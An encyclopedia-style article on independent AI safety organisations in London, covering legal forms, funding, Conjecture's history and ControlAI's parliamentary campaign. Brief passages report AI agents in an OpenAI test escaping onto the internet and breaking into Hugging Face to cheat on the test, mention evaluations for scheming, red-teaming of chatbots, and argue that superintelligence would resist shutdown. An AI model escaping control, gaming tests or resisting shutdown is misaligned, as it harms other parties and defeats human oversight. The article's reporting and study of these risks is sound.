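# Independent AI safety companies and nonprofits founded in London

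## What these organisations are and how they can be set up

AI safety is work to prevent serious harm from artificial intelligence, above all from systems more capable than today's. Much of it happens in universities, government bodies and frontier AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general models. Since about 2019, and mostly since 2022, people in London have also founded organisations outside all three. Some do research, others advise ministers, lobby Parliament or guide wealthy donors, and a few sell testing services.

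These organisations are independent in that no AI laboratory, university or ministry set them up or runs them, though they may work closely with all three. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, does some of that testing with OpenAI, and the British government is a customer of Faculty, a London AI company. Not all of the organisations have stayed wholly in London. Apollo Research now has a San Francisco office, and two of the nonprofits have American legal entities.

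### What the work consists of

The most technical work is research on the models themselves. A language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, consists of billions of numbers that an automatic training process has adjusted, and nobody can tell why the model gives a particular answer just by reading them. Interpretability is the study of these inner workings. When the start-up Conjecture introduced itself, one example it gave was finding where a model stores a fact and editing it there (Conjecture, 2022). Such research supports alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend.

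Evaluators test a model's behaviour by putting it in a prepared situation, such as a task with an opportunity to cheat, and recording what it does. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists a 2024 test of OpenAI's o1 model before its public release. The group's main concern is scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend. Some evaluators now have nearly the same access to a company's models and records as an employee. In November 2026 Apollo Research reported on a pilot of such access at OpenAI, in which six evaluators spent four months on the company's training, evaluations and internal use of models.

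The Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank in Whitehall, the district of the British ministries, advises officials on policy. It offers the government practical steps to prepare for extreme risks. CLTR's *About* page lists a major accident after AI has come into use in critical national infrastructure as one of these risks.

Campaigners want to change public opinion and the law, and they work in the open. ControlAI asks people to write to their MPs in favour of a ban on developing superintelligence (broadly, AI that far exceeds human ability across most tasks). Its staff also brief parliamentarians in person. They began with no contacts in December 2024, and within sixteen months about three full-time advisers had gathered 125 signatories from several parties for a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. These figures come from *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary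 outreach*, an appraisal that recommends further funding for the group.

Grantmakers decide where some of the money for this work goes. A rich person who worries about AI but cannot judge the research can ask Longview Philanthropy to recommend grants, or give to one of its funds. Longview says on its *About* page that it does not accept donations from frontier AI companies, or from their founders and board members, so that its grantmaking stays independent of them.

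Customers, rather than donors, fund commercial testing. A bank about to launch a chatbot might pay a firm to try to trick the chatbot into revealing account details. This is called red-teaming, or deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its weaknesses. Other firms sell AI assurance, which means measuring and reporting whether a system meets stated requirements. Apollo Research has a related product, Watcher, which monitors AI agents as they write software and is meant to catch dangerous actions before they do damage.

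The London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA) supports other people's work through a shared research centre, which it opened in September 2023. Fox, Brozowski and colleagues, who introduced LISA, listed Apollo Research, the small company Leap Labs and the training organisation BlueDot Impact among the centre's tenants.

The main organisations, as they stood in December 2026, were these:

| Organisation | Founded | Legal form | Main activity |
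|---|---|---|---|
| Longview Philanthropy | 2018 | American nonprofit with a British subsidiary limited by guarantee | Donor advice and grantmaking |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | 2019 | Company limited by guarantee | Policy advice |
| Conjecture | Announced 2022 | Private company with venture investors | Alignment research |
| Apollo Research | 2023 | Fiscally sponsored project; public benefit corporation from 2026 | Evaluation and research on scheming |
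| London Initiative for Safe AI | 2023 | Not stated at launch | Shared offices and training |
| ControlAI | By 2024 | Company limited by guarantee; separate American nonprofit form | Campaigning |

Faculty and several smaller firms that sell testing and interpretability tools also belong to this group.

### The legal forms

A founder in London can choose among several legal forms, some of them American. The choice affects who controls the organisation, what funding it can accept and how much political activity it may undertake.

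**English charities.** Trustees control a charity, and all its purposes must be charitable in law and benefit the public. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, describes four structures in *Charity types*. Two, the charitable company and the charitable incorporated organisation (CIO), are legal persons, so they can employ staff and sign contracts in their own name. Their trustees are generally not personally liable for what the charity does. Trustees of a trust or an unincorporated association lack this protection. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group formerly called the Effective Altruism Foundation, has been a CIO since July 2021, according to the Commission's *Governance: Center on Long-Term Risk*.

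A charity can take grants and donations, reclaim tax on gifts and earn money from contracts. A charitable company cannot distribute a surplus to its members, so it cannot offer venture investors a return.

The limits on charities' political work depend on the difference between a purpose and an activity. The Charity Commission's *Campaigning and political activity guidance for charities* defines a political purpose as furthering the interests of a party, or securing or opposing a change in the law, in policy or in the decisions of public bodies, in Britain or abroad. No charity may have such a purpose, even alongside charitable ones. This is because a charity must benefit the public, and for constitutional reasons neither the Commission nor the courts are in a position to rule on whether a new law would do so.

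A charity may still lobby for a change in the law to further its charitable purpose. It can brief MPs, organise a petition, or support or oppose bills. It may even put all its resources into political activity for a time, as long as this does not become its continuing and sole activity. The campaign must serve the charity's own purpose. The Charity Commission's *Political activity and campaigning by charities* gives the example of an animal sanctuary, which may not campaign for human rights overseas, however worthwhile its trustees think that is. A charity may not support a political party or candidate.

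In one of the Commission's examples, it would refuse to register a group set up to oppose an airport runway, but would accept an environmental group that lobbied against the same runway as part of wider work. The courts similarly ruled that an organisation that existed to end all animal experiments in Britain could not be a charity, since only a change in the law could achieve its aim. By the same reasoning, a body whose whole purpose was to secure a statute against superintelligence could not be a charity, but one that existed to advance research on AI risks probably could be, and could argue for the same statute as part of its work.

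Putting pressure on a private company does not count as political activity, so a charity with a suitable purpose could campaign for an AI company to test its models more thoroughly without coming up against these limits. The Charity Commission has also tried to dispel excessive caution. It complains in its guidance that some charities censor themselves, and *Charities and campaigning* (2026) restated its support for their right to campaign.

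A **company limited by guarantee** has guarantors instead of shareholders. Each guarantor promises to pay a fixed sum towards the company's debts if the company cannot pay them. The government's guide *Set up a private limited company* describes the guarantors as the owners, but the company puts its profits back into its work instead of distributing them to the guarantors. Its money usually comes from grants, donations and membership fees.

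A company limited by guarantee may or may not be a charity, though *Set up a charity* explains that a charitable company must take this form. Without charitable status, the company can pursue political purposes freely but gives up a charity's tax advantages. The Charity Commission names this as an option for campaigners who want that freedom. ControlAI's *About Us* describes the group's British entity as a company limited by guarantee. CLTR's legal entity, Alpenglow Group Limited, is one too, and *Alpenglow Group Limited*, a page from the company-data service Endole, dates its incorporation to 11 November 2019.

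**Private companies with venture investors.** A company limited by shares raises money by selling shares, and it can pay its profits to shareholders. Each share usually carries a vote, according to *A guide to legal forms for business*, so new investors normally gain some control. Founders can prevent this by keeping most of the votes. Conjecture's founders said they held a supermajority of the voting shares and full control of the board, and had told investors they never wanted to give up control. Such a company can also earn money from products, and the charity rules on politics do not apply to it.

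**American nonprofits** have a board of directors and no shareholders, and their legal types are named after sections of the federal tax code. A 501(c)(3) public charity is the nearest equivalent of an English charity. Its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but lobbying may not be a substantial part of its work, and it must stay out of election campaigns. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without that limit and do some electoral work, provided electoral work is not its main activity. Its donors generally get no deduction. ControlAI operates in the United States as a 501(c)(4).

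Longview Philanthropy's *Organizational Structure* describes an American 501(c)(3) nonprofit whose subsidiary is a British company limited by guarantee. An earlier version, *Organisational Structure*, described the two as separate and independent, each with its own board. Control can therefore move from one country to the other without either body changing its legal form.

A new group can operate as a **fiscally sponsored project**, without a legal entity of its own. An established nonprofit, the fiscal sponsor, receives and administers its money. The project's leaders direct the daily work, but the sponsor is legally responsible for the funds and signs the contracts. The project can receive grants and donations but not investment, because it has no company shares to sell. The sponsor's legal status determines the limits on political activity. Fox and colleagues saw sponsorship as attractive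 to researchers because they would otherwise have to set up a legal structure before accepting a grant. LISA planned to offer sponsorship itself.

Apollo Research (2026) explained that when it left its sponsor, it hired an outside firm to value the intellectual property it wanted to take, then paid the nonprofit that price.

**Public benefit corporations.** Apollo Research left its previous arrangement to become a public benefit corporation, an American for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. *OpenAI's new structure* reproduces an announcement in which OpenAI planned the same form for its own business, with its mission as the public benefit. Shareholders elect the board. The company can sell shares and products, receive philanthropic money, and lobby without the restrictions of charity law. Philanthropy still pays for part of Apollo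 Research's governance work and research.

The duty to weigh a purpose is looser than the duty of charity trustees, who may use the charity's assets only for its purpose. A founder who wants firmer protection for the company's purpose has to add it. Apollo Research, for example, reserves board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and have a mandate to put the mission first.

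### Government, funders and effective altruism

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government body that tests advanced AI. It began in 2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce and was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. Fox and colleagues described Apollo Research as one of its partners, and distinguished its evaluation of frontier models from the more basic research they hoped to house at LISA.

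Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, is a large funder of AI safety. Its money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research General Support* announced a grant of $2,178,700 on top of earlier support in June 2023. Open Philanthropy also recommended three grants totalling about $3.3 million for Longview's running costs.

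The Survival and Flourishing Fund makes grants to organisations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Its main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. By June 2022 the fund had given CLTR more than $2.8 million, according to EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*.

Many founders and funders came from effective altruism, a movement that took shape around 2010 among people who wanted to use evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good. Some of them concluded that preventing catastrophes, including those that AI might cause, was among the best uses of money and careers. The movement's influence varies between organisations. CLTR lists the movement's focus on important, neglected and tractable problems as one of several inspirations, alongside social justice and private-sector risk management. At Longview Philanthropy, many senior staff have pledged to give away at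 least a tenth of their income.

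## Conjecture, an alignment company funded by venture capital

Conjecture set out to pay for alignment research with venture capital and product sales instead of grants. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it in London in March 2022, with five early employees. Leahy and Black came from EleutherAI, a volunteer collective they had started with Leo Gao in 2020 to build an open counterpart to GPT-3, then OpenAI's largest language model. Alfour had run Marigold, a firm of more than 30 people that developed software for the cryptocurrency Tezos. According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, Buteau's summary of Leahy's interviews and writings, Leahy later gave the limits of volunteer work as one reason for starting a company.

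### Investors, control and secrecy

The investors named at the launch were mostly technology entrepreneurs. They included Nat Friedman, a former head of the software platform GitHub; Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe; and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Daniel Gross, Arthur Breitman and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that November, also invested. Ian Hogarth invested through the venture firm Plural, which reasoned that alignment would probably become a key feature of advanced AI because people would prefer safer and better-aligned models, all else being equal. In June 2023 the British government made Hogarth chair of its AI taskforce, which later became AISI.

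In April 2022, Adam Shimi, who ran the company's incubator for researchers, hosted a public question session called *AMA Conjecture, A New Alignment Startup*. The AI researcher Ethan Perez asked why an alignment group needed products when donors had plenty of money and profitable products tend to speed up competition between AI companies. Leahy answered that Conjecture had wanted an eight-digit sum quickly. Grantmakers at the time mostly gave less than that, and they attached more conditions than the venture investors Leahy had met. Leahy hoped that within five years he could turn a billion dollars into many teams of three to ten people, each pursuing its own approach to alignment. Leahy said the plan would have changed if philanthropists had offered $200 million a year.

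Leahy argued that Conjecture would not need to train more powerful models to compete, because existing ones could already support far more products than anyone had built. A largely separate team would build Conjecture's products.

To protect the founders' control of the company, Leahy held the only board seat and would have a triple vote if the board grew. A participant in Shimi's session asked what would keep Conjecture on humanity's side if it were the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Leahy replied that people have no reliable way to bind themselves like this, and could offer only a record of past conduct and a pledge to stay in control.

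Conjecture also decided that, by default, it would not publish its research or release its models. It was worried about infohazards, which are information that can do harm by spreading. A discovery that makes a model easier to direct may also make it more useful, and so help companies that are racing to build AGI. Leahy argued that secrecy should be the default because researchers can publish an idea later but can't take it back once it is out. The policy split research into closed projects and gave only the chief executive access to all of them.

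### The first research programme

According to the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, Conjecture began with three lines of work: new ways of reasoning about large language models, interpretability that works at scale, and the history and philosophy of alignment.

A neuron, the basic computing unit of a neural network, often responds to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call this polysemanticity, and it means that nobody can understand a network by giving each neuron one label. Conjecture's interpretability team proposed the "polytope lens", under which they studied regions of possible inputs, called polytopes, instead of neurons. In many networks, a neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the total if it is positive, or zero if it is not. With two inputs, x and y, a neuron that computes x − y is active wherever x is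 larger, so it divides the plane of possible inputs along a straight line. Thousands of neurons together divide the possible inputs into polytopes. Within each polytope, the same neurons are active and the whole network reduces to one linear formula. The team found less polysemanticity when it studied polytopes than when it studied neurons.

Lee Sharkey, who had worked on the polytopes, then led a study of sparse autoencoders. These start from the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that takes the first one's internal activity, x, re-expresses it using a larger set of units, and then tries to reconstruct the original from them. Training minimises

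‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

where x̂ is the reconstruction, fᵢ is the activity of unit i, and λ sets how heavily the training penalises activity. The first term rewards accuracy. The second keeps most units at zero, so that each tends to settle on a single recognisable concept. Larger laboratories later took up the method. Beren (2026), in *Intellectual Progress in 2025*, recalled having "helped start the SAE boom" while at Conjecture, SAE being short for sparse autoencoder. That is a participant's own estimate, but the method did spread much further than anything else the company worked on.

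The best-known conceptual work was the essay "Simulators", by two people who shared the pseudonym janus. A language model learns to continue all kinds of text. If the text begins like an interview with a physicist, the model continues it as a physicist might. Other openings lead it to write as a liar or a child. "Simulators" proposed thinking of the model as a simulator and of these characters as "simulacra" that it runs. On this view, an observer can learn little about the model from the goals a character expresses.

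Refine, the incubator, took in five people in 2022 to develop new research agendas of their own.

### Conjecture's verdict after eight months

In November 2022 Conjecture published *A retrospective after 8 months of work*, an unusually harsh assessment of itself. It said that most of its efforts had made no meaningful progress on alignment. It judged the current practical use of polytopes "negligible" because the work had not enabled researchers to do anything new with a network. "Simulators" was popular, but experienced researchers who already had intuitions about language models had not found it helpful. Refine had taught its participants about the field but had not produced the radically different agendas it was set up for, and Conjecture planned no second round. Other organisations had praised the secrecy policy, but none had publicly adopted one like it.

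Conjecture used a severe standard to reach this verdict. It wanted results that plainly worked, which few research groups have after eight months. The verdict also came a few weeks before the team's report on sparse autoencoders. Conjecture was more positive about having acted as fiscal sponsor for two training programmes in London.

Fundraising had gone badly too. The founders had chosen venture capital to avoid the conditions that grantmakers impose, but then spent much of 2022 seeking money from the established alignment funders, partly during a stay in the Bay Area. This took far more of the senior staff's time than they had expected. Conjecture also admitted to spending several months making its research easy for funders to follow, which slowed the research. It concluded that it should have built products and approached venture investors sooner. It set up a product team, moved to shorter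 research cycles and promised to publish rougher work more often.

### Cognitive emulation

The company also narrowed its research to a single agenda. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) proposed postponing the attempt to build an AGI with the right goals and first building systems whose limits people could predict. In *2 Years*, Leahy (2024) explained this as choosing control over alignment. A controlled system does exactly what its user tells it to do, while an aligned system wants what its user wants. Leahy considered alignment a much harder, unsolved problem.

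Developers usually train one large model on as much data as they can to make it as general as possible. They then correct its behaviour with further training, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer, and connect it to tools so that it can act. Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* called a version of this the risky "default" path. The further training corrects behaviour that developers can see but leaves the model's inner workings as obscure as before. A model that behaves well in familiar situations may therefore fail strangely in new ones.

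In cognitive emulation, engineers would break a task into the steps a person would take and build a separate component for each. They would write ordinary code where they could and use language models only for the steps that code could not handle. Once each component was reliable, they would combine the components into longer procedures. The explainer *What is Conjecture's research agenda?* gives chess as an example. A successful system would play well for the same reasons that a good human player does, so a person could follow its reasons for a move. A conventional chess program may play better, but it chooses moves by searching through millions of positions, which no person could retrace.

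An office task shows the difference more fully. Suppose an employee claims £141 for a dinner for three, and company policy allows £45 a head. With a general model, the accounts department might paste in the claim and the policy and ask whether to pay. The model answers yes or no and gives a reason, but the reason is more generated text and need not match whatever produced the answer. A system built by cognitive emulation might work like this:

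1. A language model reads the receipt and fills in two boxes, the total and the number of diners. It can do nothing else.
2. Ordinary code checks that both figures appear on the receipt and stops if either is missing.
3. Code divides 141 by 3 and gets £47.
4. Code compares £47 with the £45 limit and passes the claim to a manager.

The manager can read the record of every step. If four people had in fact eaten, the record would show the mistake in the first step, and engineers could test and repair that component alone. Anyone can also tell in advance that the system cannot pay the claim, because no component has access to the bank account.

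Leahy said that such a system would write worse poetry than GPT-4 but could carry out ten simple tasks in order every time. This is difficult because errors accumulate. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time and the errors are independent, a chain of ten steps succeeds about 90 per cent of the time, and one of a hundred only about 37 per cent. This is why Leahy wanted building blocks with perfect accuracy. The announcement included no test results to show that Conjecture had built them.

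The proposal has a deeper difficulty with tasks that people cannot describe as a series of steps. A scientist, for example, usually cannot write down how to have a good idea. If one component has to contain a powerful general model to do the hard part, much of the obscurity returns inside that component. The limits on a system also depend on the people who run it to keep them in place. According to Buteau, Leahy acknowledged that someone could make a bounded system dangerous by removing its limits or running it in an open-ended loop, and that the agenda did not solve alignment.

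Outsiders found this hard to assess because Conjecture withheld most of the technical details, saying that other companies were racing to build AGI. One reader of *Cognitive Emulation* wrote that a small organisation is useful when others can adopt parts of its work, as they could with Conjecture's interpretability research, but that cognitive emulation would matter only if the company succeeded on an extraordinary scale. Another welcomed the proposal because it was very different from other approaches and not obviously bad.

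### From Tactics to cognitive software

Conjecture's first product, the transcription service Verbalize, came out in early 2023 and had little to do with cognitive emulation. A later product, Tactics, was its attempt to sell cognitive emulation. Conjecture described Tactics as programming for the AI era and said customers could review every step of a process. It offered to build custom systems for selected large companies or let their own programmers use its tools. Leahy thought the commercial and safety cases were the same, since businesses want software that carries out instructions reliably.

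*A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, December 2024) put the idea in terms of software engineering. Leahy and Alfour defined cognitive software as programs for jobs that a manager could explain to an intern on a sheet of paper but that nobody can yet write as conventional code. They argued that AI developers lacked the engineering habits such programs need, and compared the field to Oracle's database, which a former employee said had grown to millions of lines of code that nobody fully understood. According to the employee, engineers ran millions of tests for days after every small change, then worked through the thousands that failed.

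Leahy and Alfour thought AI was in a worse state because a neural network has no readable code. A software test can check one small part of a program in isolation, but an evaluation of a model only scores what the whole model does on chosen examples, and a change that improves one score may unpredictably lower another. According to Buteau's summary, they proposed borrowing specifications, separate modules and testing from established software engineering. Formal guarantees about a system's behaviour remained a speculative, long-term hope.

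### The anonymous critique of 2023

In June 2023, two anonymous critics published a long assessment of Conjecture as part of *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*. They had shown the company a draft, and they included its reply in full. Its executives called the draft a "hit piece" and declined to answer it line by line, so some of the points below have only a general response.

The critics judged Conjecture's research mainly by its public work. They thought all of it together would fall short of a workshop paper, one of the less demanding forms of academic publication. They found its assumptions unclear and its evidence selective, and noted that none of it had been peer reviewed. Conjecture agreed that its output had been weak, said it had already admitted this publicly, and complained that the critics were attacking strategies it had since abandoned. The critics replied that it had published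 too little about its new strategy, cognitive emulation, for anyone to judge it. One reader defended the company because it had presented its posts as preliminary, and because a group looking for a rare breakthrough should expect many failures first. The critics thought $10 million and about twenty staff were a lot to commit to speculation. The later spread of sparse autoencoders, which the critics mentioned only in passing, gives the reader's defence some support.

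The critics also thought the company had grown too fast, by their count from four employees in late 2021 to at least 22, most of whom joined in 2022. They argued that a research group should stay small until it has a promising direction, because a large staff makes it harder to change course. Conjecture's reply did not address this point. Several interpretability researchers left after the company turned to cognitive emulation, including Sharkey, who went on to co-found Apollo Research. The two people behind "Simulators" had already left in late 2022.

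The critics also worried that if Conjecture's products sold poorly, it might start training more powerful models to keep up with competitors. They believed that venture investors owned about a third of the company and that most of these investors had no particular interest in alignment. They recommended a rule that would give voting control to an independent board once some trigger was met, such as a certain level of investment. Conjecture's response did not address this proposal or explain what would restrain the company itself. It argued that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic were building superintelligence because their leaders wanted to, regardless of what investors demanded, and that anyone worried about a race should oppose those companies and push for a ban.

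Some criticisms of Leahy's conduct are easier to check than others because they concern documented events. As a student in 2019, Leahy claimed to have reproduced OpenAI's GPT-2, but the copy turned out to be weaker than the smallest official version. Leahy publicly explained the errors. The critics also said that EleutherAI had added a competitor to the race by helping the image-generation company Stability AI get started, and that Leahy had gone back and forth on whether to release models openly. Conjecture objected that the critics were presenting mistakes Leahy had admitted as signs of low integrity, and that they themselves called Leahy's arguments for releasing models plausible. The critics then made the tone of this part more neutral.

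Other allegations rest entirely on unnamed sources. One safety researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in making products, when its main focus was safety. Others said that Conjecture had exaggerated its standing in the field to government officials, and that its lobbying was reducing goodwill among policymakers. The critics said these people had asked for confidentiality and conceded that this made the claims difficult to answer, as Conjecture also complained. Some public evidence supports the company on the first allegation, since Leahy had said openly in April 2022 that the products were there to pay for alignment research.

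The critics also accused staff of reacting defensively to private feedback, again citing unnamed sources. Conjecture replied that it had a standing offer to debate anyone in public and had sometimes turned down private debates with people who did not want to be on the record. It had also arranged written discussions with prominent researchers in late 2022. The Alignment Forum hosts one between Leahy and Rohin Shah of DeepMind, and another between Alfour and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

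Conjecture said that most of the material came from confidential talks with funders in August 2022. The critics disagreed, saying that more than 90 per cent of it was based on public information and their own impressions, but they removed two details that might have come from those talks.

### The end of the company

Conjecture did not become the large research organisation that Leahy had described in 2022. The critics said that it raised roughly $10 million that year and attributed its slower growth in 2023 to difficulty raising more. In February 2024 Leahy said that the company had 20 staff, and that most of what it had tried had not worked but it now had its first enterprise customers. Built In's undated company profile, *Conjecture*, lists 17 employees.

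Commercial competition and the need for money led Conjecture to change its product again in 2025, according to Buteau, who draws on a retrospective Leahy published in 2026. Leahy, who had been chief executive throughout, announced in March 2026 that the company was coming to an end.

By then Leahy had largely given up the idea that a technical company could solve the problem. In its first months Conjecture had doubted that AI developers could coordinate, but it reversed that view before the end of 2022. By the time of the 2023 critique, it was calling for a ban on superintelligence. Leahy had advised ControlAI, which campaigns for such a ban, and left Conjecture to become ControlAI's US Director.

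## ControlAI, a campaign to prohibit superintelligence

ControlAI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, which Conjecture's leaders also came to favour. Andrea Miotti, who had worked on policy at Conjecture, founded the group in 2023 and still runs it. Its early campaigns dealt with the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the European Union's AI Act, and deepfakes. In late 2024 it began briefing British legislators individually on the risk of human extinction from superintelligence.

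Jaan Tallinn is one of ControlAI's backers, according to press reports. ControlAI names parliamentary supporters but no donors on the page about its British work, so readers can't tell from that page how much the group depends on any one donor. It had between 9 and 15 full-time staff during 2025 and early 2026. Neither its British company nor its American nonprofit is subject to the lobbying limits that apply to charities.

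### The argument for a ban

ControlAI bases its case on the claim that nobody knows how to control a machine far more capable than its makers. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who has taken the group's proposals to the Commons, set out the argument in *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, an article for the parliamentary magazine The House. He wrote that if companies build a superintelligence with anything like today's methods, it will improve itself, copy itself and resist shutdown. By this argument, a country that built one would endanger itself and everyone else rather than gain a weapon.

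Lord Browne, a former Defence Secretary who signed ControlAI's statement, compared superintelligence with nuclear weapons in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, some of the scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere, and they went ahead after calculating that this was extraordinarily unlikely. Browne argued that AI scientists cannot offer similar reassurance, because the leading ones who warn of extinction see no technical means of controlling a system more intelligent than people. This is a good reason for caution, but nobody has calculated that superintelligence would be fatal either, so the case for a ban rests on expert judgement and the lack of a known safeguard.

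Both sides can point to recent events. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped onto the internet and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. According to Sobel, the agents were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) mentions reports that OpenAI took a week to notice. The agents were far from superintelligent, and Hugging Face contained the attack. But OpenAI, a leading developer, had lost track of agents much weaker than the systems it hopes to build.

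Browne wanted Britain to prohibit superintelligence and then build a coalition of states that would do the same. On this view, no state has an interest in anyone creating something that no one can control, so all states should in principle be able to agree to a ban. That follows only if governments accept that control is impossible. A government that trusts its own engineers to control superintelligence, or expects a rival to build it regardless, still has a reason to continue developing it.

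### The Direct Institutional Plan

Under its strategy, the Direct Institutional Plan, ControlAI writes specific policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. It then tries to inform everyone with a part in the democratic process, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and asks each of them to take a public position. ControlAI assumes that many politicians have never heard anyone make the argument against superintelligence plainly.

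ControlAI's work in Parliament has five stages. Staff write to a politician they have never met and ask for a meeting. At the meeting they explain the extinction risk and ask for a signature on a short statement. They then encourage the new supporter to speak publicly, and finally to act in Parliament, for example by asking a question, requesting a debate or sponsoring an amendment.

ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It credits specialised AI with helping science, medicine and public services, but describes superintelligent AI as a threat to national and global security. It then asks Britain to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems, but does not mention a ban. A politician could sign it while wanting nothing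 stricter than compulsory safety tests, so the number of signatures overstates the support for prohibition.

The appraisal by lgonza and a co-author has the fullest figures, which cover the period up to 5 May 2026. Of the 125 signatories, 93 were at Westminster, split almost equally between the two Houses, and 32 were in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings, including one with the Prime Minister's office.

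About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who met ControlAI and did not already support the campaign signed afterwards. Even if all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted politicians, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures. Many of the 125 signatories must therefore have signed by email or before their briefing began. ControlAI has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, about a quarter of them in Britain. Its British subscribers have sent over 10,000 emails to politicians, and the appraisal attributes between five and ten of the signatures to these emails.

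Growth in the published total then slowed or stopped. At the end of July, Ahmed still put the number of supporters at "more than 125". Meanwhile, the campaign had begun asking for more than a signature on the statement. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in favour of an actual ban.

### Comparison with other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and ranked it among the fastest and most efficient they had found. They belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped to found. They disclosed this, and also that ControlAI had commented on their draft. Much of their data came from ControlAI itself.

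The ranking depends on which signatories are counted. All 125 of ControlAI's signatures in 16 months average 7.8 a month, slightly above the rate of the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership. The People's Pledge recruited 87 MPs in about 12 months, but its total includes no members of devolved legislatures. The table gives only Westminster figures, with monthly rates calculated from the appraisal's totals.

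| Campaign | Supporters at Westminster | Months | Supporters a month | MPs a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 93 MPs and peers | 16 | 5.8 | About 2.9 |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| The Big Ask | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

By this measure, ControlAI recruited more slowly than the People's Pledge, and it recruited MPs at less than half the rate. It kept pace with Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill and which the appraisal describes as ControlAI's closest equivalent.

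ControlAI had a harder start than the People's Pledge or the Big Ask. The People's Pledge had a wealthy Labour donor as its chair, and 61 per cent of the public already wanted a referendum. The Big Ask, a Friends of the Earth campaign for a climate law, mobilised about 200,000 people to write to their MPs, and it asked MPs only to sign an early day motion, a parliamentary petition that commits them to little. ControlAI had no such advantages, and few politicians had thought about superintelligence. Its performance was impressive for a team of about three advisers, although the claim that it was among the fastest campaigns holds only if devolved politicians are counted.

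Signatures do not guarantee legislation, and the other campaigns had very different results. The Big Ask got a climate bill into the government's programme 18 months after its launch, and Parliament passed it two years later. The Conservative Environment Network had more than 130 MPs at its peak, but fell to 49 when the Conservatives lost the 2024 election. ControlAI has supporters in all the main parties, which gives it some protection against a similar loss.

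ControlAI's greater weakness is in government. lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 AI-related ministerial meetings with the industry and its allies from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. They warned that the counts are not directly comparable, because the companies focus on ministers and ControlAI on backbenchers. But ministers control most of the Commons timetable and usually the votes.

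### Debates and the kill-switch amendment

The first parliamentary results came in the House of Lords. In a debate on 8 January, a peer called on the government to acknowledge the extinction threat, prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and champion an international prohibition, according to Hansard (2026), the official record. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support (Hansard, 2026). In February, Baroness Berger, another supporter, asked when superintelligence might arrive. Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030, then pointed to the AI Security Institute's work on assessing serious risks (Hansard, 2026).

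On 18 March Sobel and other MPs tabled an amendment, NC12, to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill to protect the computer systems behind essential services. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. NC12 would have allowed the Secretary of State to order the shutdown of a data centre or AI system in an "AI security or operational emergency".

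UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* required reasonable grounds to believe that, in such an emergency, someone or something had compromised a relevant computer network and that an AI system in a data centre had caused or contributed to this. The system need not have acted autonomously, so the power would have covered a criminal gang using AI as well as a system acting by itself. The threshold of harm, as lgonza and the co-author summarised it, was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to infrastructure, serious damage to national security or severe harm to human life. If an agent running on a server in Slough began disabling hospitals, the minister could have had the building shut down, but not if the server was in Virginia.

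The amendment would also have required the minister to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* highlighted the amendment's definition of superintelligence as AI that can autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight and upset international stability. ControlAI thought this might become the first definition of the term in any law.

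As of 3 June, the Commons had still not considered NC12. When MPs finished the bill, they voted down several other changes. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that they rejected, by 258 votes to 151, a proposed register of states that threaten British cyber security. Sobel then urged the Lords to take up the kill switch in the autumn.

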